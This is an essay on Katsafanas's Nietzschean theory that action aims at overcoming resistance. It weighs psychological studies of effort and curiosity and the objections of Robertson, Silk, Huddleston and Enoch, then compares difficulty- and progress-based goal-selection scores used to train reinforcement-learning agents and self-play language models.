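Experience sampling covers activities that laboratory studies tend to miss, such as playing tennis or the piano. But people choose these activities themselves, and usually choose ones they are good at. A pianist who is happiest while playing a difficult sonata may like the difficulty, the music, playing well, or noticing that she has improved. Kool and colleagues mention flow as an internal reward that might outweigh the cost of effort, so someone can think effort is a cost and still accept that flow exists.

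*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that effort counts against an option but can also add to its value. It claims that the same outcome can be more rewarding if we have worked harder for it, and that people sometimes choose an option *because* it takes effort. The second claim is much closer to the power aim, since the first could also be true of the blizzard walker. *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) still describes effort as something people typically avoid, yet also value and pursue. *Effortful pastimes are perceived as more meaningful than those requiring minimal effort* (Inzlicht, 2025) concerns meaning, which isn't the same as enjoyment, since someone can find learning Greek meaningful and still dread parts of it.

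People may value hard-won results more because they need to justify their effort. David and colleagues point to this old idea, in which someone who has suffered for a goal infers that it must have been worth it. The results in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026) partly fit this explanation. Effort made a reward more valuable afterwards when participants worked for themselves, but less valuable before, during and after the work when they worked for someone else. If people wanted to overcome resistance for its own sake, one would expect effort to add some value in both cases, because they face resistance whoever gets the money.

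There is less evidence that people choose effort for its own sake. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them nothing extra. Some said that the task was interesting, that they didn't want to sit and wait, or that they wanted to stay in practice. The researchers also suspected that the task was too easy for anyone to mind. Participants may have preferred an easy task to boredom, which doesn't show that they would choose a hard task over an easy one.

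In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, people who could choose between a hard and an easy task strongly preferred the easy one overall. Some people sometimes chose the hard task, especially when it promised a larger reward. How much the hard task slowed a person down helped predict whether they would choose it. So some people who appear to seek difficulty may just find the task easier than others do.

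Other differences between people do seem to be differences in what they want. According to *Cognitive effort investment*, people with a high "need for cognition", which psychologists define as being willing to think hard and enjoying it, discount a reward less when getting it takes mental effort. Beliefs matter too. National Affairs' *Inside the mind* describes three studies by Christopher Mlynski and colleagues, with 1,461 participants, in which people who more strongly rejected the idea that demanding work drains a limited supply of willpower were more likely to choose harder levels of a task. Such differences don't refute the power aim, since it can vary in strength, but they make it more likely that a taste for difficulty comes from character and upbringing rather than from the nature of action.

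A 2026 review by Nathalie André, Roy Baumeister and others takes a position between the two camps, arguing that people avoid wasted effort rather than effort itself. André summarises it in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*. Ten-month-old babies try harder after watching an adult persevere with a difficult task, and children of about six smile more after a hard success than after an easy one. André thinks that none of this would be possible if effort were intrinsically unpleasant. That is too strong, because the children smile after they succeed, so they may be enjoying the success even if they disliked the effort.

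The smiles are good evidence that people enjoy hard-won success, but André's general view gives Katsafanas little support. André compares effort to money, a neutral cost that people are happy to pay when they get enough in return. Someone who gladly pays for a concert ticket would still take the same seat for less, and on this view people would likewise take the same reward for less effort. Katsafanas thinks people want the resistance as well as the result.

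### Choosing what to learn

To separate a taste for difficulty from a taste for improvement, an experiment needs a task that is difficult and can't be learned. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) included one in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, such as the size of a flame, and this feature determined the food. The next family had a second feature that didn't affect the food. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so players couldn't learn to predict it.

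Everyone practised each family 15 times and then had 250 free turns. The researchers asked 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other 186 could play as they liked. Players in both groups were paid a dollar.

| Share of free turns | Players asked to learn | Players with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest family | 21% | 33% |
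| Irrelevant feature added | 19% | 21% |
| Two features together | 23% | 22% |
| Random, unlearnable | 37% | 23% |

The players given no instruction matter most here, because nobody had given them a reason to seek difficulty. As a group, they slightly favoured the easiest family. But the 52 of 186 who mastered all three learnable families favoured the two hardest, much like players preparing for a test. Of the 196 players asked to learn, 88 mastered all three. The 196 as a group spent more time on the random family than on any other, perhaps hoping to find a rule, though it offered plenty of resistance that nobody could overcome.

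Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices. They assumed that the appeal U of a family i at turn t depends on the player's recent success and recent progress:

U(i, t) = w_PC × PC(i, t) + w_LP × LP(i, t)

PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family. LP (learning progress) is the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The two weights, w_PC and w_LP, differ from player to player. A negative w_PC means the player favours families she often gets wrong, and a positive w_LP means she favours families where her results are changing. The model with both terms described the choices better than a model with only one for 71% of the players asked to learn and 74% of the others.

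This is direct evidence that learning progress affects what people choose to do, but it doesn't show that everyone likes improvement. The average weight on progress was 0.08 in the group given no instruction and 0.06 in the group asked to learn, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. With an average that small and a spread that wide, the weight must have been negative for some players. Those given no instruction preferred doing well, with an average weight on success of 0.26, while the average for those asked to learn was −0.23.

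Ten and colleagues compared players whose choices mainly followed progress with players who mainly chose families they got wrong. After about 80 turns, the second group drifted towards the random monsters, which had no rule to learn, while the first was more likely to stay with the hardest family that had one. By the end, players who followed progress had a 64% chance of mastering all three learnable families, compared with 35% for those who sought low success rates. A person who simply seeks difficulty can therefore get stuck on an impossible task that someone following progress would have a reason to leave.

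Other studies also connect curiosity more with learning than with effort. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expected to spend on getting an answer didn't change how curious they were about it. If curiosity were a wish for resistance, one would expect a harder search to increase it. However, *The Curious U*, a 2025 review, notes that the learning progress theory has no standard account of how people compute progress, and that several mechanisms would fit it.

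The game supports Katsafanas only indirectly. A player who leaves a family once she has mastered it may want new resistance, as he would say, or she may want to learn and have nothing left to learn there. A task that people can complete, but that stays difficult after they stop improving, would distinguish these motives. Someone who only wanted to improve would stop doing it, while someone who wanted resistance, like the climber on her familiar rock face, would continue.

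### From human tendencies to an aim of action

Even a very strong tendency to seek resistance would not establish Katsafanas's claim that every action aims at overcoming it. Experiments usually report averages over people and choices, and an average can be high while many actions lack the aim. If psychologists found that all humans always sought resistance, Huddleston's objection would still stand, because a feature shared by all human actions need not be what makes them actions.

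Kool and colleagues' results don't show that people want as little resistance as possible in their lives, because someone can avoid effort in one task and seek it in another. A student who picks the easy deck in the laboratory may be saving her energy for a difficult piece of music that evening. But the results do count against the claim that *every* action aims at overcoming resistance, because choosing a card is an action, and most participants preferred to meet less resistance in doing it.

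Katsafanas could say of the easy deck, as he does of the sitcom, that it still offers some resistance, which the person aims to overcome. But then either choice of deck would fit the theory, and neither the experiment nor the studies he cites in his favour could count for or against it. If he wants the preference for moderate challenges to support his theory, he has to let a preference for the easy option count against it.

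## From an aim of action to reasons for acting

Suppose every action does have the power aim. By Katsafanas's Success principle, which he uses to derive reasons from aims, everyone who acts then has a reason to seek and overcome resistance. By itself, this gives people very little guidance. Katsafanas finds some resistance even in watching a sitcom on the couch, so every action already fulfils the aim to some extent, and a reason to fulfil it is a reason to do anything at all. For the theory to guide people, he has to show that they have *more* reason to do what offers more resistance. He tries to show this using his other constitutive aim, agential activity.

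### Approving of what one does

Katsafanas contrasts a person who deliberately spurns someone with a person who avoids him out of an anxiety she hasn't recognised. The first seems more active in what she does. On his definition, a person is active in producing an action if and only if (a) she approves of it, and (b) further knowledge of the motives that led to it would not undermine her approval. The anxious person may approve of staying at home tonight because she believes she is tired. If she would stop approving on learning that she was afraid of meeting him, she meets (a) but not (b).

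Agential activity is the aim of being active in this sense. Katsafanas argues for it from the roughly Kantian idea that people have to regard themselves as free when they decide what to do. He claims that it is a constitutive aim of *reflective* action, in which people are conscious of themselves as choosing. The power aim is meant to cover every action, but an argument that needs both aims will apply only to reflective ones.

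Like the power aim, agential activity gives little guidance on its own, because it doesn't limit what a person may approve of. Someone who collects bottle tops, knows exactly why he does it and is happy about it satisfies the definition. Robertson reports that Katsafanas wants to avoid a theory on which anything is acceptable as long as the agent approves of it. Katsafanas therefore uses the two aims together, so that facts about power limit what people can stably approve of.

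Leffler argues that the definition faces counterexamples, and that it relies on our values, which are too fickle for the role Katsafanas gives them. If a person's values change from week to week, whether she would still approve of her action after learning her true motives depends partly on when she learns them. Robertson adds that stable approval might itself be passive. A man brought up to obey may approve of his obedience, even after he learns where it came from, because his upbringing has left him unable to see it any other way. He meets both conditions of the definition but doesn't seem to be in charge of what he does.

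### The argument for seeking more power

Katsafanas explains why constitutivists need an aim that people can fulfil to different degrees. If the feature that makes something an action were also the standard for a good action, every action would be good. Constitutivists can avoid this by requiring only that an action *aim* at the standard, just as a chess player only has to try for checkmate. They also need a standard that actions can meet more or less fully, so that some actions are better than others.

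Velleman proposes self-understanding as the aim of action, and Katsafanas asks why anyone with that aim should pursue more than the minimum. A person might have the aim and be satisfied with a little self-knowledge, just as many people want to know about quantum physics and are content with a popular book. Robertson calls this the "why bother" objection. It also applies to power, since someone who already meets some resistance in watching television could ask why they should look for more.

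Katsafanas's answer in his 2013 book has roughly the following steps, which combine the reconstructions by Silk and Robertson:

1. Anyone who performs an action aims to approve of it in a way that would survive full knowledge of what caused it.
2. Will to power is among the causes of every action.
3. So, merely by acting, a person is committed to approving of will to power.
4. Someone who approves of an aim cannot justifiably decline to fulfil it as far as possible.
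5. So everyone who acts is committed to seeking as much power as possible, and to rejecting values that conflict with it.

The first step comes from agential activity and the second from Katsafanas's argument about drives. Together they are meant to give power a status that self-understanding lacks, since a person can aim at self-understanding while wishing she didn't. According to Katsafanas, a person who disapproved of will to power could not stably approve of anything she did, because will to power would underlie all of it.

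Silk questions the third step because a person can endorse an action, knowing what caused it, without endorsing the cause. His example is an action that came from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the festering resentment of people who feel powerless. Someone who lived up to Nietzsche's ideal of loving one's whole fate might embrace the action but reject the resentment that produced it.

The same thing happens in ordinary lives. Imagine a surgeon who discovers in middle age that she chose medicine largely to outdo her sister. She finds the motive petty but is still very glad she became a surgeon. By Katsafanas's definition, she was active in choosing her career, because learning about the motive did not undermine her approval of the choice. The definition doesn't require her to approve of the motive.

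Katsafanas could reply that will to power is different because it is behind everything the surgeon does. She can disown her rivalry and still have other motives that she respects, but if she found the motive behind *all* her actions repugnant, she might struggle to approve of any of them. This seems right, but it shows only that an active person can't be repelled by will to power. She could still be indifferent to it, because Katsafanas asks only that her approval of her actions survive the discovery that this aim lies behind them, and an indifferent person meets that condition.

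Silk has a second objection to this step. Suppose someone aims to help the neediest person in the world but deplores showing mercy to enemies. If the neediest person turns out to be Bert, his arch enemy, it is far from clear that he aims to help Bert. Similarly, a person can aim to approve of whatever caused her action without aiming to approve of will to power, even if will to power was the cause. Silk admits that the inference looks better if it is put in terms of commitments, but he complains that Katsafanas uses "aim" and "commitment" interchangeably. The difference matters because Katsafanas derives reasons from aims. If people are only committed to approving of will to power, he needs a further principle that commitments of this kind also give reasons.

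The fourth step is open to the objection that Katsafanas raised against Velleman. Silk observes that a person can reasonably endorse the aim of making money without endorsing the aim of making as much as possible. Katsafanas's defence, as Robertson quotes it, is that nobody can approve of fulfilling an aim in every action and also ask why she should strive to fulfil it. But the person who wants a comfortable income already accepts that she should make money, and asks only why she should make more than she needs.

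Silk also suggests a way to do without the fourth step, though he offers it on behalf of Velleman and Korsgaard. A horror film aims to be scary, and the scarier it is the better, but its makers don't have to aim for the greatest possible scariness. Having an aim that comes in degrees may just mean that more counts as better. Katsafanas could then say that more resistance is better with respect to the power aim, without appealing to approval. But Velleman could say the same about self-understanding and Korsgaard about the unity of the agent, so Katsafanas would lose his main argument that his theory is better than theirs.

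### Television or philosophy

Katsafanas holds that the reasons that come from power are pro tanto, meaning they have some weight but other reasons can outweigh them, so people shouldn't always do whatever is hardest. In an example that Robertson quotes from the book, Katsafanas has worked for several hours on a difficult philosophical problem and could either continue or watch television. The problem offers far more resistance, but he is tired and badly wants a break, and he accepts that he may have most reason to watch television.

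He thinks the balance of reasons changes over the long run. If the choice is between many evenings of television and many evenings of philosophy, power gives him a reason to do philosophy and a reason not to watch television every evening. His other motives favour television on some evenings, but usually not on all. If each reason has the same weight, he will typically have more reason to choose the life with philosophy in it. Because the reasons from power are always present, no single one has to be especially strong.

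Suppose that on each of ten evenings he has one reason from power to do philosophy. On three of those evenings he also has two reasons to watch television, because he is tired and a friend has recommended the programme. He then has more reason to watch television on those three evenings, by two reasons to one. Over all ten evenings, however, he has ten reasons to do philosophy and six to watch television.

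Robertson's first objection to how Katsafanas counts reasons is that it is unclear why power should supply a reason *against* television as well as a reason for philosophy. If I have a reason to help Ann because I can do her the most good, it doesn't follow that I have a further reason not to help Bob. At most, "don't help Bob" is another description of the same reason. The invented numbers do not include these extra reasons, so philosophy still leads by ten to six.

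Robertson's next point is more damaging. Watching television also involves overcoming some resistance, so power gives a reason to do that too. Adding one such reason for each evening puts television ahead by sixteen to ten. If the person values both activities, as Robertson assumes, the result is a tie. Either way, the fact that power always provides reasons no longer favours philosophy. This problem comes from Katsafanas's reply about the sitcom.

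The obvious repair is to give a reason more weight when the resistance is greater, so that an evening of philosophy counts for much more than an evening of television. Robertson points out that Katsafanas's argument relies on equal weights, which are hard to believe in because they would make a reason to help someone in desperate need no stronger than a reason to go on playing chess. This may be a little unfair to Katsafanas, who says only what follows *if* the weights are equal and could be simplifying. But if he gives up equal weights, he has to explain why greater resistance makes a reason weightier, which is the "why bother" question again. He could answer it with the comparison to the horror film, but not with the argument from the number of reasons.

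According to Silk, Katsafanas also argues that anyone who systematically neglects power systematically ignores reasons. Silk replies that a person doesn't ignore a reason when she acts on a stronger one. For example, someone who spends most evenings with her children after weighing this against the difficult book she could be writing has taken the book into account.

Even if the argument worked, it would not settle which projects people should take up. Robertson quotes Katsafanas as saying that the theory shows us "how to go on, not how to begin". A person starts with the projects and values she has, and uses power as a standard for correcting them. The theory is more useful to someone wondering whether her work has become too easy than to a school-leaver choosing between medicine and music.

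### Values that conflict with power

On Katsafanas's view, Robertson explains, people's other values arise from their valuing things within a particular culture, not from will to power, and these values also give reasons. But power has a privileged position. A person can resolve a conflict between two ordinary values by dropping either one or finding a compromise, but she should reject any value that conflicts with power. She therefore first tests her values against will to power and discards those that fail, then decides what to do in light of power and the remaining values. Katsafanas thinks that the values at risk of being discarded include compassion, equality, the absence of suffering and others that Nietzsche attacked.

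Katsafanas justifies giving power priority over other values by saying that people can reassess and change those values but cannot stop aiming at power. But being unable to give up an aim is not enough by itself to give it priority. A smoker who can't shake his craving but could easily give up running does not therefore have a reason to give up running when the two conflict. Katsafanas would answer that the smoker can disapprove of his craving, whereas everyone who acts is committed to approving of will to power. Power's priority therefore depends on the third step of the argument, and on the claim that being committed to power means being committed to more of it.

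Robertson tests the idea on an imaginary woman whose values of compassion, charity and peacefulness fit together well. Why should she reject them? It can't be that every agent automatically rejects such values, because she and many other people don't. A second answer is that she isn't fully acting when she follows them, but then she may ask why she should want to act fully. Katsafanas has confirmed that he intends a third answer, that she does act but has more reason to pursue projects that involve more power. The example of television and philosophy was meant to support this claim. If it doesn't, she has a reason to seek resistance, but her compassion also gives her reasons, which may be stronger.

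Silk finds a contradiction in combining this privileged position with pro tanto reasons. In an example from the book, a person could put her hand in a fire. Suppose that will to power gives her some reason to do it, and that she values her safety, which gives her a stronger reason not to. By Katsafanas's definition, a value conflicts with power if it implies reasons to do things that power gives reasons not to do. Valuing her safety therefore conflicts with power, and values that conflict with power give no reasons. So her safety can't outweigh the reason that power gives her, although Katsafanas's point about pro tanto reasons was that other values sometimes outweigh them.

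Silk suggests that Katsafanas should count a value as conflicting with power only if the two disagree in enough different circumstances. Concern for one's safety would pass this test, because it seldom opposes worthwhile challenges, and it could then outweigh power when the fire is lit. This removes the contradiction, but which values people should reject under the theory would now depend on where the threshold is set, and the aim of power doesn't determine that. Compassion might well pass too, since helping people is often difficult.

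### Whether aims create standards

All of this assumes that having an aim gives a person a reason to fulfil it. Katsafanas's principle for this is called Success. Katsafanas's book states it only in terms of a standard of success, and the 2018 chapter adds reasons. Robertson thinks the difficulty lies in this addition. A burglar who gets away with the jewels has met the standard of success for burglary, and we may call him a good burglar, but this describes how effective he is without granting that he had any reason to steal them.

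Katsafanas told Robertson that he is proposing, as a foundation for the theory, that acting successfully is realising the constitutive aim, and that he doesn't regard this as an unsupported assumption. Robertson answers that this foundation needs support, at least if "successfully" is meant in a sense that gives reasons. He suspects that they ultimately disagree about whether a constitutivist has to justify it at all.

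In a simpler form of this complaint, Enoch argues that "You inescapably do this" is no better as a basis for "You should do this" than "You actually do this". Katsafanas replies that he starts from what people inescapably *aim* at. An actor who means to stumble can do it well or badly, but there is no such standard for someone who trips on a crack in the pavement. Any aim gives the person who has it a reason to act, and an aim's inescapability explains only why everyone has that reason. An alcoholic who aims to have another drink has a reason to have it, though his other aims may outweigh that reason.

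Huddleston doubts that aims create standards even in chess. The rules make checkmate the way to win, and people count as playing chess when they adopt that goal. The standard did not grow out of an earlier desire to capture kings, and without it players could not even think of themselves as trying to win. So the fact that players aim at checkmate and have it as their standard does not show whether the aim or the standard comes first. If the standard comes first for action too, then what people ought to do doesn't depend on their aims, and constitutivism fails to explain where reasons come from.

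Chess may be a misleading case because its rules existed before any of today's players. Still, some aims do seem to create standards. If I decide to walk to the river before lunch, my decision makes reaching the river a standard for my walk. But this standard matters only as much as my plan does, and I can cancel it by changing my mind.

Huddleston imagines an aim that people can't cancel. Some misguided economists spray the atmosphere with a potion that alters everybody's brain. From then on, in everything people do, they strive to satisfy their own preferences as much as possible, and they no longer strive for power. Huddleston accepts that their reasons have changed in a thin sense, since they now succeed or fail by a new measure, but he doubts that the potion could determine what they have *most* reason to do.

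Huddleston says that if Katsafanas agrees that satisfying preferences could be the aim of action, his theory is little better than a crude version of the view that reasons come from whatever people happen to want. If Katsafanas objects that satisfying preferences isn't *really* the aim of action, he seems to be relying on an idea of what actions should aim at, and the reasons no longer come from the aim.

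The first answer fits better with what Katsafanas says about the alcoholic. He can hold that the potion gives everyone a new pro tanto reason and that other reasons may outweigh it. He would find it harder to accept that satisfying preferences would gain the privileged position he gives to power. If people should test their values against the aim they can't escape, then after the spraying they should test them against the satisfaction of their preferences, and discard any that get in the way. A person who gave up a lifelong commitment for this reason would seem to be a victim of the economists, not someone who had corrected her values. One could object that an aim produced by a potion isn't inescapable, because another potion could remove it. Huddleston answers that Katsafanas bases the power aim on human psychology, which somebody could presumably alter too.

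Huddleston also objects that a theory of pro tanto reasons leaves out the most important ones. Katsafanas needs other reasons to explain why people shouldn't always pursue the most difficult project, which may be wicked or pointless, and the power aim doesn't explain why those reasons have force. Katsafanas can answer this, since he thinks that *all* aims give reasons. But then an ordinary theory, on which reasons depend on what people aim at and value, explains most reasons, and he adds one universal aim to it. That position is still interesting, but it is more modest than a theory in which the nature of action explains reasons in general.

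### Why be an agent?

Enoch's best-known challenge to constitutivism accepts that agency has a constitutive aim. Suppose that two people move their rooks diagonally, and someone tells them that this isn't chess. They can answer that they are playing shmess, which is just like chess apart from that rule, and that the norms of chess don't concern them. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks the constitutive aim of agency. If told that it is not really acting, it can say that it is happy with shmaction and ask for a reason to be an agent instead.

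Katsafanas replies that shmactions are impossible. By "action" he means any intentional activity, so an intentional activity that isn't an action would be a contradiction. In the book, as Robertson quotes it, he adds that someone who decided to perform a shmaction would already be acting, because deciding is an action and has action's constitutive aim. So nobody can opt out of action by deciding to, the way players can give up chess for shmess.

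Robertson has doubts about this because deciding may not be an action and, even if it is, its aim may not carry over to what follows. For example, I might stably approve of deciding to leave my job but not of leaving it. People also often act without reflective decisions. Someone who follows the values of those around her without much thought may not be trying to determine her behaviour for herself, so she may lack the aim of agential activity even though she does things on purpose. Robertson doesn't regard these points as decisive.

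Katsafanas concedes that the objection succeeds against any constitutivist who takes "action" to mean more than intentional activity. His own position therefore depends on his earlier claim that every intentional activity aims at overcoming resistance. Huddleston's imaginary creatures, who pursue goals but have no interest in resistance, would be shmagents with respect to power. If such creatures are possible, Katsafanas can't dismiss shmagency as a contradiction.

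His replies to the two main objections are also in tension. To make action inescapable, he needs a standard for aiming at power so low that even the viewer on the couch meets it. But the lower the standard, the harder it is to explain why anyone should go further. If he raises the standard so that acting does commit people to seeking difficulty, many people will turn out not to be acting in this sense, and they can ask why they should start.

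Other constitutivists, including Ferrero, have argued that a shmagent could not even raise its question, because asking for reasons is already an exercise of agency. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) doubts that this is true or that it would help. A being that never acted might still be able to think about philosophy and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. More importantly, it doesn't matter who asks the question. Enoch imagines a philosopher who argues, in a philosophy paper, that nobody should write philosophy papers. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, the rest of us still ought to stop writing them.

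On one reading, Velleman replies that a request for reasons needs a standard for what would count as an answer, just as "How does one win?" makes no sense until we know the game. If the question is why one should *choose* agency, the standards of agency must settle it, since choosing is something agents do. Paakkunainen objects that this assumes what Velleman needs to prove. If a bet meant that I would probably lose my home unless I lost a game of chess, the rules of chess would still determine how to win, but not which moves I should make.

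Paakkunainen answers that constitutivists don't need to posit a reason to be an agent. We can explain why a hundred objects are red by how their surfaces reflect light, without appealing to another red object. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why certain considerations are reasons, without a prior reason to be an agent. If such a reason came from something other than agency, constitutivism would no longer be the basic account of reasons. If it came from agency, constitutivists would have to explain it along with all other reasons. Enoch's demand therefore adds nothing to the task they already had, which is to show how the standards of agency produce reasons.

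This deals with the demand for a reason to be an agent, but it does not answer Robertson's and Huddleston's objections to Success. Paakkunainen accepts that constitutivists must defend Success and sketches how they could. On this view, reasons are the considerations a person takes into account when she deliberates well. If deliberating well is the same as exercising agency well, the standards of agency determine what our reasons are.

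Other activities show the gap in this proposal. A jewel thief can deliberate very well as a jewel thief and still give weight to all the wrong things. To show that agency is different, a constitutivist would need an independently supported account of agency whose standard of good deliberation closely matches our considered judgments about what people have reason to do. Such a match would probably not be an accident. Enoch calls the constitutivist idea natural and attractive in *Constitutivism on Rabbits Hats and Holy Grails*, a later chapter that examines Michael Smith's version.

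Katsafanas would have trouble using this approach. If resistance always counts in favour of an action, then a short-sighted man who deliberates well should see some advantage in not knowing where he left his glasses, and few of us think he has even a slight reason to mislay them. The theory fits our judgments better for large choices, such as a career, where people often do count difficulty in favour of an option. But Katsafanas also wants to use power to criticise values most people hold, including compassion and equality. If the theory is justified by its agreement with our considered judgments, each judgment it overturns weakens the case for it.

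## Learning objectives that reward goals at the edge of competence

An autotelic agent wastes its time if it keeps practising what it already does perfectly or attempting what it can never do. Ideally, it would practise the goals at which it stands to improve most. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, put this ideal into a formula. If P(g, t) is the agent's chance of reaching goal g at time t, the value of making k practice attempts at g is

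P(g, t + k) − P(g, t)

Nobody can know this number without making the attempts, so designers use substitutes. Some measure how difficult a goal currently is for the agent, and others measure how much the agent's results on that goal have changed lately. The two kinds of score are similar for many goals, but they differ for goals that depend on luck and for skills the agent is losing.

### Scores for difficulty

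In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk to any point in a U-shaped maze. The ant earned a reward only if it got close to its goal point within a time limit. At first it could hardly leave its starting place, so most points brought no reward, and without any successes the learning algorithm couldn't distinguish better movements from worse ones. Points that the ant always reached were also of little use, because they left nothing to improve.

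Florensa and colleagues therefore wanted to train the ant on goals of intermediate difficulty, which they defined as goals that satisfy

R_min ≤ R(g) ≤ R_max

where R(g) is the probability that the current policy reaches goal g within the time limit. They set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9, and found that the exact values hardly mattered. All goals inside this band count equally.

One neural network generated goals as points in the maze, and a second learned to tell points inside the band from points outside it. Training pushed the first network towards points that the second classified as inside. As the ant improved, the generated points moved further along the maze, but only about 20% of the goals were in the band at any stage.

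Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a graded score from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and others. For a level of a game or simulation that the agent solves with success rate p,

learnability = p(1 − p)

Learnability, p(1 − p), is zero if the agent always or never succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. The first factor, p, is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from. The second, 1 − p, is the most that its success rate could still rise. Their product is a rough estimate of the expected improvement. Tzannetos and his co-authors proved, for two simple learning settings, that always choosing the goal with the highest learnability is equivalent to choosing the one with the largest expected improvement at each step. Learnability is also the variance of a success-or-failure result, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

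The method needs no network to generate goals. By default, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training then uses those levels, and half uses new random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed this as a replacement for methods based on regret, which were then the most popular of their kind. Regret is the gap between the best possible performance on a level and the agent's own. Except in very simple tasks, nobody knows the best possible performance, so these methods must estimate regret. When Rutherford and colleagues tested two common estimates in a simulated navigation task, neither reliably picked out levels that the robot could solve only sometimes. As a result, the robot spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

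### Scores for progress

Colas and colleagues trace the idea of rewarding learning progress to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991 and to a 2004 paper by Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. Their robot arm estimates progress from its record of self-tests. Let C(i, n) be its average result on its last 300 tests of task kind i, after n tests in all. Its learning progress is then

LP(i) = C(i, n) − C(i, n − 300)

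The goal sampler chooses task kind i with probability

ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / Σ|LP(j)|

where N is the number of kinds and the sum runs over all of them. Colas and colleagues set ε to 0.4, so 40% of choices are random and the rest are in proportion to *absolute* progress. The vertical bars remove the sign, so falls count as much as rises.

This method works if engineers have sorted the goals into a few kinds, so that the system can keep a record for each. A goal written in ordinary language is harder to track, because there may be thousands of others and the agent may never try the same one twice. MAGELLAN, the 2025 system by Gaven and colleagues, deals with this by training a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the description of a goal. The system also stores earlier versions of the predictor. The score of a goal is the absolute difference between the current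 prediction and an earlier one:

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Because the model represents similar goals similarly, practice at growing a carrot can also change its prediction for growing a tomato. The system can therefore estimate progress on goals it has never attempted.

### Language models that set their own problems

Researchers have moved from robots in mazes to language models that write problems and then try to solve them, a method called self-play. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. As the proposer, the model usually writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The computer checks the answer, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

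The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the system lets the solver attempt the problem several times and calculates its average success, s. The proposer's reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

This reward measures only difficulty, though Zhao and colleagues introduce it as a measure of how much the model should improve by training on the problem. It favours the hardest problems that the solver gets right at least once, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver makes ten attempts at each problem, the proposer earns 0.5 for a problem solved five times and 0.9 for one solved only once. Learnability is higher for the first problem.

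The robot arm's sampler only follows a rule for dividing up practice, so calling it "a system rewarded for choosing hard goals" was imprecise. The phrase is accurate for Absolute Zero, where the reward for difficulty changes the model and makes it more likely to propose similar problems in future.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a challenger and a solver in turn. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives its reward for the challenger as

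1 − 2 × |a − ½|

where a is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when a is one half.

R-Zero can therefore compute the challenger's reward without the right answer, but the reward measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. If the solver divides its answers equally between two wrong ones, the challenger gets the full reward for a problem that the solver never solves. If the solver always gives the same wrong answer, the challenger gets no reward, just as it would for a problem that the solver had mastered.

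### Six goals under five scores

Suppose an agent has six possible goals, one of which is to call the toss of a fair coin. For each goal, the table gives the agent's earlier and current success rates, followed by each score.

| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | In the band? | p(1 − p) | Absolute progress | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
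| Nearly mastered | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes, just | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Improving | 0.3 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Being forgotten | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the R-Zero column, we assume that the agent's most common answer is right, except for the impossible goal, where we assume that the agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

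All five scores are low for both the mastered goal and the impossible one, but they differ on the coin flip. Each of the difficulty scores rates it the same as the improving goal, because the agent succeeds at both half the time. Absolute progress is zero for the coin flip, because the agent is getting neither better nor worse at calling coins, and is highest for the skill that the agent is forgetting.

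These differences affect how the agent spends its time. Florensa and colleagues choose evenly among the goals in the band, so the agent would spend a quarter of its practice on the coin flip for as long as training lasted. If the six goals were six kinds of task for the robot arm, the arm's sampling rule would give about 37% of the practice to the skill being forgotten, 27% to the improving one and 17% to the one nearly mastered. The coin flip would get only 7%, the share every task receives from random choice.

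The scores also miss a distinction that matters for Katsafanas's theory. Suppose the climber who returns each summer to the same rock face reaches the top about half the time and has stopped improving. She still has something to overcome, whereas a person calling a coin flip can succeed only by luck. But their success rates are the same, so every score in the table is the same for both activities. Both are worth choosing under the difficulty scores, and neither is under absolute progress.

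### Goals that depend on luck

Researchers have to account for cases like the coin flip, or the imaginary television that switches channels at random, because real environments contain a lot of unlearnable noise. In the argument for learnability, 1 − p represents room for improvement, but an agent can't improve at a coin flip.

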